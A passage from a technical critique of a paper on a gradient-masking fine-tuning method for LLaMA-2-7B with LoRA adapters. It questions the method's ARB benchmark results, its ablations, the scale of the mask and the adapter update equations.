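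In the main result, the method reached 79.4% accuracy on a test based on ARB, a collection of advanced reasoning problems, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers also tested versions with parts of the method removed or replaced. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, and none were given for the modified versions.

| Training | ARB accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 ± 0.6 |
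| PCGrad | 70.5 ± 0.6 |
| SAND-mask | 71.4 ± 0.7 |
| Full method with randomly paired problems | 73.6 |
| All four subjects, no mask | 75.1 |
| Full method with a binary AND-mask | 77.3 |
| Full method | 79.4 ± 0.5 |

Averaging the gradients of the four subjects without the mask already gives 75.1%, so the mask accounts for only 4.3 of the 14.3 points. The other ten are puzzling, because averaging gradients over all the subjects is pooled training, and ordinary fine-tuning is described as using the same problems. The ordinary run may have done worse because it processed fewer problems. Its accuracy is close to the 65.8% for training on a single subject, and the researchers attribute most of their method's extra training time to processing four problems per set. The unmasked version also beats PCGrad and the SAND-mask, which were supposedly trained on the same data.

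The test with random pairs is the best evidence for gradient agreement. Compared with using no mask, accuracy is 4.3 points higher when the mask compares matched problems and 1.5 points lower when it compares unrelated ones, as expected if matching matters. The effect is larger than in any random-grouping test on images so far in this comparison.

The numbers are hard to rely on because each change to the method lowers accuracy by exactly the same amount on all three tests in this comparison. Replacing the matched sets with random pairs lowers it by 5.8 points on every test, using the AND-mask by 2.1, and omitting the projection step by 3.2. Scores that vary by about half a point between runs would rarely produce identical drops.

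It is also unclear how new the test problems are. The researchers say they withheld ARB's law and biology problems during training, but law is one of the four subjects in the matched sets, and the science problems include biology. When they let versions of the same seed problem appear in both training and test data, ARB accuracy rose to 89.2%, slightly above GPT-4.5's 88.7%. This leak can affect the ARB score only if the test shares seed problems with the training sets, so the test is probably not the standard ARB collection. Splitting the data by seed problem removes the leak, but GPT-4.5 may still have written the test problems in the same style as the training problems.

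The total variance in the model's internal representations across the four versions of a problem also fell, from 0.142 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.031. This supports the idea that the model treats the versions more alike, but the measure depends on scale. Halving all the values in a layer and doubling the weights applied to them would cut the variance to a quarter without changing the predictions.

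### The strength of the mask

For each entry $j$ of a weight matrix, the method computes the variance $V_j$ of the four subjects' gradients and multiplies the average gradient by

$$M_j=\exp(-\tau V_j),\qquad \tau=0.5 .$$

Unlike the mean-to-deviation ratio, this depends on the absolute size of the gradients. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies every variance by 100 and can reduce a mask of 0.84 to almost zero. The paper mentions no normalisation or clipping of the gradients that would fix their size.

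Without such a step, the mask would probably do almost nothing. If each subject's gradient for a matrix has a length of at most 1, a common limit in language-model training, the variances of its entries add up to at most 1. No entry can then have a mask below 0.61, and at most 49 entries can have one below 0.99. Each matrix that the method adapts in LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries.

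The reported effect of $\tau$ is hard to reconcile with variances that small. Accuracy on ARB falls to 76.5% at $\tau=0.1$ and 77.1% at $\tau=2$, even though such small variances would make the masks nearly identical at all three values. The researchers call the mask nearly uniform at 0.1 and nearly binary at 2, which would require single entries to have variances of around 1. Either the gradients were extremely large or the code rescales them in a way the paper doesn't describe.

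Even when this kind of mask is strong, $M_j$ is never exactly zero, so the update vanishes only where the average gradient does, and masked training can stop only where pooled training could. In the running example with colour correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.1, the AND-mask raised test accuracy from 10% to 75%. Training with the exponential mask would end at the pooled optimum of (0.37, 0.46), and accuracy would stay at 10%. The researchers present the nonzero mask as an advantage because it avoids dead zones. In a network with many minima, the mask could still lead training to a better one, but it doesn't make a spurious minimum any less stable.

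### Returning to low-rank adapters

The method fine-tunes the model through low-rank adapters (LoRA). These keep each original weight matrix fixed and add a trainable product $AB$ to it, where $A$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. A conflict between subjects might be spread across both factors, so the researchers combine the two gradients into a full-sized matrix before masking. They report that ARB accuracy is 4.6 points lower when they mask the gradients of $A$ and $B$ directly.

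With $g^A$ and $g^B$ for the gradients of the two factors, the printed formula for the full-sized matrix is

$$\hat g=g^B A^\top+B^\top g^A .$$

Neither product is defined, because the first multiplies two 16 × 4,096 matrices and the second multiplies two 4,096 × 16 matrices. Removing the transposes and reversing the order of each product gives $A\,g^B+g^A B$, which has the right dimensions. To first order, a training step on both factors changes their product by $-\eta$ times this matrix.

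The return to the adapters has a more serious problem. The method approximates the masked matrix by $U\Sigma Q^\top$, keeping its 16 largest components. It then uses $\Delta_A=U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $\Delta_B=\Sigma^{1/2}Q^\top$ as the gradients for the factors, because their product gives back the approximated matrix. But the optimiser subtracts them from $A$ and $B$ separately. With a plain gradient step, the new product is

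$$(A-\eta\Delta_A)(B-\eta\Delta_B)=AB-\eta\,(\Delta_A B+A\,\Delta_B)+\eta^2\,\Delta_A\Delta_B .$$

The masked gradient $\Delta_A\Delta_B$ appears only in the last term, where it is tiny and has the wrong sign. It doesn't determine the middle term, which dominates. Reversing the sign of a column of $U$ and the matching column of $Q$ leaves their product unchanged but reverses the corresponding part of both updates. The same masked gradient could therefore raise or lower the loss. Since the reported models did learn, the code probably differs from the printed equations.

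The number of trained weights doesn't match either. The paper gives 83 million, but rank-16 adapters on 128 matrices of this size have 16.8 million. Anyone trying to replicate the result would first have to settle the rescaling, the update rule and the adapter size, and would need an ordinary baseline that processes the same number of problems.

Training took 4.6 hours per epoch (one pass through the training data) on eight H100 processors, twice the 2.3 hours for ordinary fine-tuning, and used 18% more memory. The SAND-mask took 4.5 hours. These times don't include having GPT-4.5 write and check four versions of every problem. In a pilot study, accuracy was about 2.1 points lower across the tests when Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, wrote the problems instead.
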